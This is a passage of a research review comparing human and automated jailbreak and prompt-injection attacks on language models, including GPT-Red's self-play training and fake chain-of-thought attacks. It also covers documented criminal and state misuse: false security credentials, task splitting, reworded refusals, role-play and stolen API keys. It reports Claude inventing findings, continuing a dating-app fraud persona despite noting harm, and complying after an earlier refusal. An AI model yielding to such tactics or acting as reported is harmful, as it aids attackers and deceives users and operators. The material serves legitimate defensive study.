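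The last column comes from a diversity score devised by Jiang and colleagues. They gave each method 30 attempts per request and recorded how often it found at least one, two, three, four and five successes that differed enough in meaning. They published the average of these five rates, which was 88.1% for WildTeaming. Adding the rates instead gives the mean number of distinct successes per request, with anything above five counted as five. AutoDAN found about one distinct success per request, so it hardly ever found a second that differed enough from the first.

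Diversity matters to a developer because blocking one prompt may leave others that work just as well. But prompts that differ in meaning can exploit the same weakness, so 4.4 distinct prompts may reveal fewer than 4.4 distinct weaknesses. Counting tactics isn't a reliable way to count weaknesses either. AutoDAN's successful prompts were nearly identical in meaning, yet the researchers counted 36 clusters of tactics in them, compared with 27 in PAIR's much more varied prompts. The clustering may have counted some tactics twice here, as it probably did in the chat logs.

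GCG has no diversity score because it was too slow to test. Jiang and colleagues estimated that making 30 candidates for one request would take about 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, all 159 requests would take one processor 99 days.

In the main comparison, every WildTeaming prompt told the model how to begin its reply, because PAIR's instructions also mention this tactic. The other tactics were chosen at random. In a separate test on Vicuna, choosing every tactic at random reduced the average number of distinct successes from 4.3 to 4.0 and the share of requests broken from 95.1% to 92.7%, so most of WildTeaming's success there did not depend on always including that tactic.

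The three later papers measured GCG's success rate on Vicuna as 56%, 90% and 97%. They used different judges and requests, and Chao and colleagues used a larger version of the model. Each paper also used GCG as a baseline for a new method. A claim that one algorithm beats another is therefore most reliable for the test it is based on.

### GPT-Red and self-play

The attacker models in PAIR, TAP and WildTeaming follow instructions but don't improve through training. In an earlier post on red-teaming, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained specifically to attack other models. It was trained mostly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks.

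GPT-Red learned through reinforcement learning, which developers also use to teach models to refuse. In self-play, the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. The program chooses a defender, a task for it and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker writes a prompt, tests it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version.
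3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not control.
4. The defender meets the final attack while carrying out its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to adapt its method to the target. Attacks made for one defender did not always work when the researchers sent them to eight others.

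In jailbreak training, the attacker's reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. Checks reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation. They also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has black-box access, meaning that it can query a defender but cannot read its parameters. But it often gets more information than an ordinary user, including token probabilities, feedback from judges and sometimes a full record of what the defender did. Few outsiders could repeat its training, which required OpenAI to update the defenders and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent commercial models.

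Wallace and colleagues also tested whether revising an attack after each reply helps. They used an untrained attacker model against a GPT-5-series defender and compared successive revisions with the same number of independent attempts. Revision worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. WildTeaming had matched PAIR without feedback, but attacks on Vicuna usually succeeded within three or four queries, which left little room for revision to help. Feedback may matter more against stronger targets.

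### A new kind of attack

Simple orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in self-play training, and more complex attacks appeared later. Wallace and colleagues call one of the later attacks a "fake chain of thought". A chain of thought is the working text a model writes before it answers. The attack puts text in that style into material the target reads, and the target treats it as its own conclusion. The tactic resembles a false credential, but it misrepresents where the text came from rather than who the user is.

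OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of the model, describes this as a novel class of attack. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a team unconnected with OpenAI devised a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI told the magazine that GPT-Red had found its version before the other team first described theirs in a blog post. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the other discovery and say their own was independent. Even if OpenAI is right about the dates, people could evidently find this kind of attack too.

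GPT-Red also used familiar tactics. In one test, after practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents by faking information that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. This is a more technical form of the false claims of privilege that human attackers make.

Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which was released before OpenAI began training its models against GPT-Red or its forerunners. They succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues report similar results, with the share of attacks resisted rising from 5.2% to 95.9%. Training on an attack should make it less effective, so this improvement doesn't show how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

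Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different results. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded 0.05% of the time. MIT Technology Review reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded just under 23% of the time, down from more than 90% on GPT-5. Wallace and colleagues also held back some attacks, some datasets and one entire type of task from training. On these, the model defended itself successfully between just over 50% and 89% of the time, although errors in the tests sometimes made a perfect score impossible.

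OpenAI also had GPT-Red create new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, where it had earlier outperformed human red-teamers against GPT-5.1. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the figure as about 3.8% and notes that a sizeable number would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. The real chances could be lower, because the successes may be concentrated in a few weak scenarios. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards in its commercial products, which should stop some of the attacks.

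## Human and algorithmic attacks compared on the same targets

In a 2024 comparison, professional red-teamers broke defended models far more often than automated attacks did. In two comparisons from 2025 and 2026, automated attacks did better than people. These results can all be correct, because the studies used different targets and goals and gave attackers different amounts of time and information, and changing the number of tries alone can reverse a result.

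### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A person who succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries. A program that succeeds on only 0.5% of attempts has a 99% chance in 1,000 tries. The program is therefore much more likely to achieve a given goal, even though the person's success rate per attempt is ten times higher. The person would need about 90 tries to reach 99%, which would take three hours at two minutes each.

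Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of a set of requests and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, the same as the person's above. But ten tries at each request would succeed on only 33% of the set, and more tries could never raise that above half.

Attempts at the same request are also not independent. A person may write a better prompt after reading a refusal, and a program's near-copies of one prompt may all fail for the same reason. The company running the model may also suspend the account. As with PAIR, more tries also create more chances for the judge to score a failure as a success.

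In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a website where anyone can try to break protected AI applications. The attempts were made between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. Typical goals were to extract a secret, reveal a system prompt or misuse a connected database, so many of the attacks were closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. Users could type into a chat page or send prompts from a program, but they could not see inside the models. The site confirmed each solution with a signed digital token, so the results do not depend on a judge's opinion of a reply.

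Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They made about 32 attempts per challenge on average. If each attempt had an independent 1.97% chance, 32 attempts would solve a challenge 47% of the time, which is close to the actual rate only by coincidence. The average describes very few users, since one made 37,698 attempts and half made 18 or fewer across all their challenges. The challenges also varied widely in difficulty. On the easiest, 28% of attempts succeeded, so three independent tries would give better than even odds. On the hardest, 0.03% succeeded, and even odds would take about 2,300 tries.

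Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. The first figure covers 347 user-challenge pairs. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied entirely on automation and 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand. Counting these mixed cases as manual instead of automated would widen the gap.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap automation caused. Only about one in twenty user-challenge combinations involved any automation, and people who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues first used simple rules, which classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. People who typed three prompts and lost interest therefore counted as manual failures, which lowers the manual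 success rate, although people who succeeded within three prompts raise it. For less obvious sessions they used a trained classifier and two language models, and they think this method labelled some manual sessions as automated.

A fairer test would compare the two groups after the same number of attempts or hours. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand often reached a solution 5.2 times as fast as the other group, but that figure covers only those who succeeded.

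### Conversations against single messages

The main result favouring human attackers over algorithms comes from Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming services. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences, each applied to the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B. The attacks aimed to make the model comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, the same family of tests that Jiang and colleagues used for WildTeaming.

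The human attackers were experienced professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages in that time. They worked through a chat window and could choose among three settings for how random the model's answers were, but had no access to its parameters or probabilities. Up to three people tried the same request, each starting from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it.

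The comparison used six algorithmic attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, with their default settings. Each had to succeed with a single message. GCG and one other attack could read the model's parameters, which the human attackers could not. GPT-4o screened the results, and human reviewers then checked them.

On the closed model CYGNET, the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, while earlier automated attacks had succeeded on none. These two figures are the least comparable in the study, because the automated result comes from a paper by CYGNET's developers and not from tests by Li and colleagues. The evidence is better for the other three defences, where Li and colleagues ran both the human and the automated attacks. On those, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, even though the combination counted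 as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

Much of the gap may come from the human red-teamers' ability to send several messages. Of their successful jailbreaks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one message. If the same share held on CYGNET, their single-message jailbreaks succeeded on only about 6% of the requests there. They would probably have done better if they had known they were limited to one message, because they would have put more work into it. Li and colleagues suggest testing people under that limit in future work. Their comparison left out Crescendo, an automated multi-message attack, because its code was not yet available.

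The study's dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations. It leaves out failed attempts and material that the researchers considered too sensitive to release, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. It is also of little use for studying combinations of tactics, because the red-teamers labeled each jailbreak only with its main tactic, though they knew that many used several. One label, "request framing", covers fictional, urgent and emotional appeals.

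Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers. Their stated aim was to show that defences that resist single automated messages can still fail in a conversation, and the results support this well.

### Shared templates and machine-written persuasion

Most people who try a jailbreak are not professionals, and many paste in a template. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that providers' policies forbid. Its "human-based" attacks were the three templates with the most votes on a prompt-sharing website, and no live user took part. One of the three was AIM, the role-play template that worked on GPT-4 but not on Claude in Wei and colleagues' tests.

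Templates stayed fixed, while automated methods could revise a prompt up to 50 times for each question, and GCG could take 500 smaller steps. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers using the method that agreed best with human labels of those the researchers tried.

AIM succeeded 62% of the time on average and GCG 57%, but these averages cover different sets of models. AIM was tested on all nine models, while GCG, which needs access to a model's parameters, was tested on only the five that the researchers could run themselves. The table separates those five from the other four, using averages calculated from the published results. LAA is an automated search that starts from a handwritten template.

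| Attack | Five models run locally | Four models reached through a service | Llama 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM template | 41% | 87% | 0% |
| LAA | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | not tested | 52% |
| GCG | 57% | not tested | 51% |

GCG outperformed the template by 16 points on the five shared models. On the four models accessed through a service, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, a template that anyone could copy did nearly as well as the best automated search.

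Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly. It answered none when they used AIM, presumably because it had learned to refuse a template so well known. GCG raised the rate to 51%, only 12 points above asking directly.

Chu and colleagues then added eight defences. The shared templates and the automated attacks that start from them became nearly useless. One filter, PromptGuard, reduced LAA's success rate to zero. PAIR and TAP, which write more varied and natural prompts, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place. The researchers attribute the difference to variety, since prompts that resemble one another are easy to recognise. If they are right, the templates failed because they were fixed and well known, and a person who reworded one might do better. In 2023, Shen and colleagues had found that changing a tenth of the words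 in old templates made them effective again.

By 2026, fixed templates had almost stopped working on some leading models, but persuasion still worked. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Language models wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks, and no human attackers took part. On Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, fixed templates, including encodings and DAN-style role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 47,000 attempts per model.

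Two other attacks, the tree search TAP and the persuasion attack PAP, ran against all three models. PAP rewrote each request once, without feedback. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful. The "answered" rows exclude attempts that received an empty reply.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
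| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Among answered prompts, tree search worked about equally well on all three models, while persuasion worked almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ in their resistance to framing, not to search. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where the two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time. He suggests that it complies when a request has a plausible professional setting, such as a researcher studying coercion. If so, ordinary users could exploit this weakness without any software by inventing such a setting.

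Each model answered a different set of prompts, so the rows for answered prompts don't compare the models on the same material. The rows for all attempts are also more relevant to safety in practice, because an empty reply is as much of a failure as a refusal for someone seeking harmful information.

A newer attacker model also wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so better attacks could explain part of its higher rate. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of search and persuasion about equally. He says the gap between the two Fable models under tree search is exactly zero when he excludes empty replies, but his table gives 9.7% and 12.1%. The difference under persuasion is still much larger, and he treats its direction as more reliable than its size.

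Franco heads the laboratory that built HackAgent, the tool that ran the attacks, so he has an interest in showing that automated testing finds problems. The figures here come from a revised version of the paper, which added Fable 5.1 and replaced a panel of three judges, one of which had approved nearly everything. The ranking still depends on how strict the panel is. If one or two judges' votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the weakest model instead of Fable 5.1.

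### Contestants, search programs and GPT-Red

Some of the most direct comparisons of human and algorithmic attacks test prompt injection. In these tests, the attacker usually tries to make an AI agent take an action, such as sending private data to a stranger. This requires a different skill from persuading a model to explain something dangerous, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in the human test, while a fixed set of old attacks broke none.

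Both people and an automated search attacked two of the defences. "Spotlighting" marks the trusted text to direct the model's attention to it, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The search used a language model to propose changes to an attack and kept the versions that scored best. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

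These results cannot show whether people or the program attacked better, because the program's figure is a success rate, while the people's figures are counts of successes without the number of attempts. A large group can also break every scenario even if each person rarely succeeds. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would do so 99% of the time. The results show that both people and programs can defeat these two defences, which had looked strong against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand, so errors in automatic scoring are unlikely to explain the high rates.

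Two automated methods were tested against RPO, a jailbreak defence. One trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks and succeeded 98% of the time, and the other used gradients and succeeded 96% of the time. Even so, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed existing automated attacks, and they called gradient methods for language models unreliable.

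Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, an attacker it trained through self-play, succeeded on 84% of the scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own copy of the competition environment. Nasr is an author of both papers, so the change in results from 2025 to 2026 is not simply a disagreement between rival groups.

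In a further test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore seems to come partly from revising its attacks against the target and partly from its training.

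The number of tries is again a problem, because Wallace and colleagues do not describe giving people and GPT-Red the same number. OpenAI's announcement presents 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios, while the paper calls its measure an average attack success rate. The two can differ widely when an attacker tries each scenario more than once. OpenAI also built the attacker, ran the test and reported the result, and no outside group can repeat the test because none has access to GPT-Red. The paper adds that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

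### The results side by side

Another test measured only human attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters. The company reported that 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

| Study | Target and goal | People | Algorithms | Main difference in conditions |
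|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Four defended Llama 3 models, 240 harmful requests | 70.4% on CYGNET | 0% on CYGNET, from its developers' paper; 19.6 to 65.4 points behind people on the other three | People had 30 minutes and many messages, programs one message |
| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | 30 security challenges | 47.6% of challenges | 69.5%, including mixed approaches | Users chose their own method and effort |
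| Chu and colleagues, 2025 | Nine models, 160 forbidden questions | 43% to 62% for three shared templates | 57% for GCG, 87% for LAA | Templates stayed fixed, and GCG faced only five models |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Defences against prompt injection | All scenarios, by more than 500 people together | Over 95% on two defences | No success rate per attempt for people |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Filtered Claude model, eight levels | 4 of 339 people passed every level | None tested | No algorithmic side |
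| Wallace and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.1, prompt injection | 13% | 84% | GPT-Red could practise on the target |
| Franco, 2026 | Three Claude models, 7,826 harmful requests | None tested | 5.0% to 8.8% for search, 0.4% to 7.6% for persuasion | No human side |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the studies count requests differently and only some used strict judges. One study may count a person's whole half-hour conversation as a request, while another counts a single message.

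### Why the winner changes

Multi-message attacks gave people an advantage in 2024 because the programs they were compared with could not carry on a conversation. Newer programs can also spread an attack over several messages, so the advantage comes from the format rather than from the attacker being human. GPT-Red is one of them, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on long conversations and on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Its 84% result is therefore a poor guide to how it would do at the task Scale AI's red-teamers faced.

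The result of a comparison can depend on how the budget is set. Scale AI's red-teamers needed between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average for a successful jailbreak, depending on the defence. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, a much weaker target, a successful PAIR attack took 34 seconds, so about 50 such runs would fit into half an hour. A skilled person may well do better than a program if both can send the same number of messages, because the person can draw on experience and on the last reply. But the program can make far more attempts for the same money. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than current automated attacks, and that controlling for cost might change the results.

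The appropriate budget depends on which attacker a developer is worried about. Someone who wants one answer can spend a weekend on a single request, whereas Scale AI's red-teamers had to work through 240 requests at up to half an hour each. A professional group might run thousands of automated attempts, but a company can limit how fast an account sends messages and suspend it after repeated violations. None of the tests in the table measured people and programs under such limits.

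Defences can also rank differently against human and automated attacks. In the Scale AI study, CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, another defence, but the human red-teamers broke CYGNET more often. A developer who chose between them using only automated tests would have picked the one that was weaker against people. This can easily happen when developers test against a standard set of known attacks, because a defence may improve on those without improving on others. The same applies to well-known human attacks, as the AIM template's failure on Llama 3 shows.

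Whether people or automated attacks do better also depends on the kind of task. Mulla and colleagues found that automation did best on challenges that needed systematic exploration. This makes sense for finding a hidden code or a gap in a filter, since a program can keep trying variations. Li and colleagues found that requests about harassment and bullying were harder for automated attacks than for people.

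Lack of expert knowledge also limits human attackers. In a separate experiment, Scale AI's red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Few of them had training in biology, and 30 minutes per question proved too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The red-teamers still beat the best single automated attack by 39.6 percentage points on 43 questions, but their success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defences.

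Finally, each result applies only to the attackers and models of its year. The automated attacks in the 2024 study included AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, and others from 2022 and 2023. GPT-Red is far stronger than these. Human attacks also become outdated. When OpenAI ran the competitors' 2025 prompt injections against GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although a grading error first made one appear successful. New attacks by GPT-Red still worked in a few per cent of attempts. This comparison favours GPT-Red, because it could adapt to the new model and the contestants could not. A fair comparison would let people attack GPT-5.6 as well.

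The tests of combined tactics are also inconclusive. The Sapienza students had a higher success rate with machine-found trigger phrases than with any family of human tactics, but FAR.AI's expert chose much better combinations than a program that picked them at random.

No study in the table compares ordinary users' composite attacks with an optimisation attack on equal terms. *JailbreakRadar* comes closest because it tested shared templates and GCG on the same questions and models, but nobody could adapt the templates after a refusal. Scale AI's study let people adapt, but they were professionals and could send many messages. To settle the question, researchers would need to recruit ordinary users and give them the same requests, target and judge as the optimisation attack. They would also need to report success rates by number of messages and hours spent, to show where one side overtakes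 the other.

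## Jailbreaks in documented criminal and state misuse

In the misuse cases that AI companies have published, criminals and state-backed groups used fairly simple jailbreaks. They claimed to have a job that would justify the request, split the work into harmless-looking pieces, or reworded requests the model had refused. The companies describe no jailbreak in some serious hacking cases.

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse of its own service. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Unlike the experiments in earlier sections, these reports describe cases with real victims, but they rarely reproduce the prompts.

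### Posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

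The group connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to ordinary tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this "role-play", but this report calls it a false credential because the operators, not Claude, were playing the role.

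This story suited the task because real testers also scan networks, try out passwords and write code that exploits weaknesses, often with the same tools. Real testers have the owner's permission, but Claude could not check whether the attackers did.

The group's software also split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

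It is hard to tell how much the splitting contributed. Anthropic says the copies of Claude did not have the wider malicious context. But Claude also kept track of operations over several days, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and wrote files that recorded an attack from start to finish. A copy doing that work would have received much more than a harmless-looking fragment. The story about defensive testing may have mattered more than the splitting, although nobody tested the two separately.

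Even when Claude complied, it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

Anthropic does not describe any particular refusal in this case. It says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that it then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The full report contains no network addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could use to check these claims.

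### Posing as competition players

In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were posing as security researchers or as students in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions to get information that its Gemini models would otherwise have withheld. In these competitions, players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text.

Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, and Gemini provided information that could help someone exploit the system. The attacker kept using the competition story for several weeks, including for phishing.

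Someone who claims to be an authorised tester is describing a real target whose owner has agreed to the attack. The competition story instead presents the target as a practice machine, so the attack would have no victim.

The exchange with Gemini is unusual among the published cases because it includes answers from both before and after the false claim. But it is only one exchange, the second prompt may have differed from the first in other ways, and the answers may have differed partly by chance.

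### From a jailbreak tutorial to a product

A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim combined a false claim about profession with other jailbreak tactics and built a commercial product on them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the case, based on research by Cato CTRL, part of the security company Cato Networks. Trim named six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards in a tutorial posted on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a tool called AI Pentest Checker on the same forum.

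In one of the six methods, the user first asks harmless professional questions to appear to be a legitimate auditor, then introduces the malicious request. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this combination of a claimed profession and gradual escalation. In another method, the user responds to a refusal by starting a new session, giving a false explanation for the interruption and making a softer version of the request.

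Trim claimed that the second method worked in 90% of attempts, but Mascellino reports no independent test of that figure. Even if it is accurate, the softer wording might explain most of the success, because a new session would not normally include the earlier refusal.

When Claude still refused, the tutorial recommended switching to other models, including Kimi and GLM-5. The finished tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to assess the most serious weaknesses and GLM-5 to write the reports on how to exploit them. Trim may have divided the work this way because the jailbreaks were less reliable for the most openly harmful part.

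The tool also included 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4. Mascellino names no victims, so the case is better evidence of what criminals try to sell than of the damage these tools do.

### Splitting tasks and rewording refusals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. In one, an Iranian attacker (GTG-30006) used free Claude accounts to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests.

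The attacker also broke the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the attacker spread this work over later, smaller sessions. It does not report how often the split requests succeeded, so the size of the difference is unknown.

People developing weapons also split their work. A group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) wanted guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to work out what had gone wrong.

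A China-based user (GTG-17001) combined splitting with a false credential. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector and wanted specifications and a proposal for a weapon to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy.

In other cases, users responded to a refusal by changing the wording. A company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia (GTG-84005), and its operator used Claude to build it. When Claude refused some requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

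A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) had Claude design a system for scoring the staff of a radio station. When Claude pointed out that some of the criteria were political, the user kept them but gave them neutral names. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims attributed to anonymous sources.

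In a Chinese police case (GTG-14021), Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anthropic doesn't explain what changed between the prompts.

Softer wording was also among the seven most common tactics in the chat logs that Jiang and colleagues studied. It requires no technical knowledge, and users can learn from a refusal which words to change.

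### Roles for the model

Several state-linked users gave Claude a role to play. In one Chinese surveillance operation (GTG-14022), the user told it to act as a senior public-opinion analyst for the Chinese government. In an operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria (GTG-14010), Claude acted as an Arabic-speaking expert who checked deceptive messages. In September 2026, the Israeli news site ynet reported that Google had found Iranian operators telling models to act as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare.

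Unlike the DAN persona, each of these roles is a job with a particular style and body of knowledge, and people with harmless aims assign similar roles to get better answers. Anthropic does not say that Claude refused the same work without the role, so the roles may not have been jailbreaks at all. Despite the roles, Claude declined when the user targeting Uyghurs asked for help with covert interrogation or with creating fake personas on a large scale.

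A China-based studio (GTG-15001) used role-play for fraud. It ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where the user had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern in the activations of small models, where signs of harm were present but did not lead to a refusal. However, written reasoning and activations are different kinds of evidence, and nobody has shown that the two patterns have the same cause.

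### Attacks without a described jailbreak

Anthropic describes no pretext in several of the hacking cases. These include a Russian espionage operation (GTG-20006), suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) and a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties (GTG-50029). Claude may have complied without a pretext, or Anthropic may have left it out.

Some of these attackers concealed which account they were using. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model, for a month. He or she used a program to rotate the keys so that the requests mixed with those of the real owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes underground services that resell such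 access.

A stolen key lets an attacker continue after a ban, though it does not make the model more willing to answer. It also mixes malicious requests with a legitimate customer's normal traffic, which could make a pattern of split tasks harder to notice.

Other users avoided refusals by changing models. One platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and it sent models with weaker safeguards the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, were trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

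The virologists also show that a claimed profession can be true. Likewise, a ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had hacked and extorted. Checking credentials could expose operators who only pretend to work for a security firm, but it might approve someone who does both legitimate security work and criminal hacking.

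Anthropic has nevertheless started to check some claims outside the conversation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme through which defenders can get help with security work that attackers could also use. The programme gives honest professionals a better way to establish who they are than stating it in a prompt.

At least one criminal group has tried to provoke refusals instead of avoiding them. ynet reports that UNC6780 hid comments about making biological or nuclear weapons in malicious code. When a security scanner based on a language model read the file, the model's safety training made it refuse to process the text, and the code escaped inspection.

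### Automated search

None of these cases involves an optimisation attack such as GCG. The nearest equivalent comes from an AI laboratory that wanted to extract Claude's written reasoning to train a competing model. Anthropic says the laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

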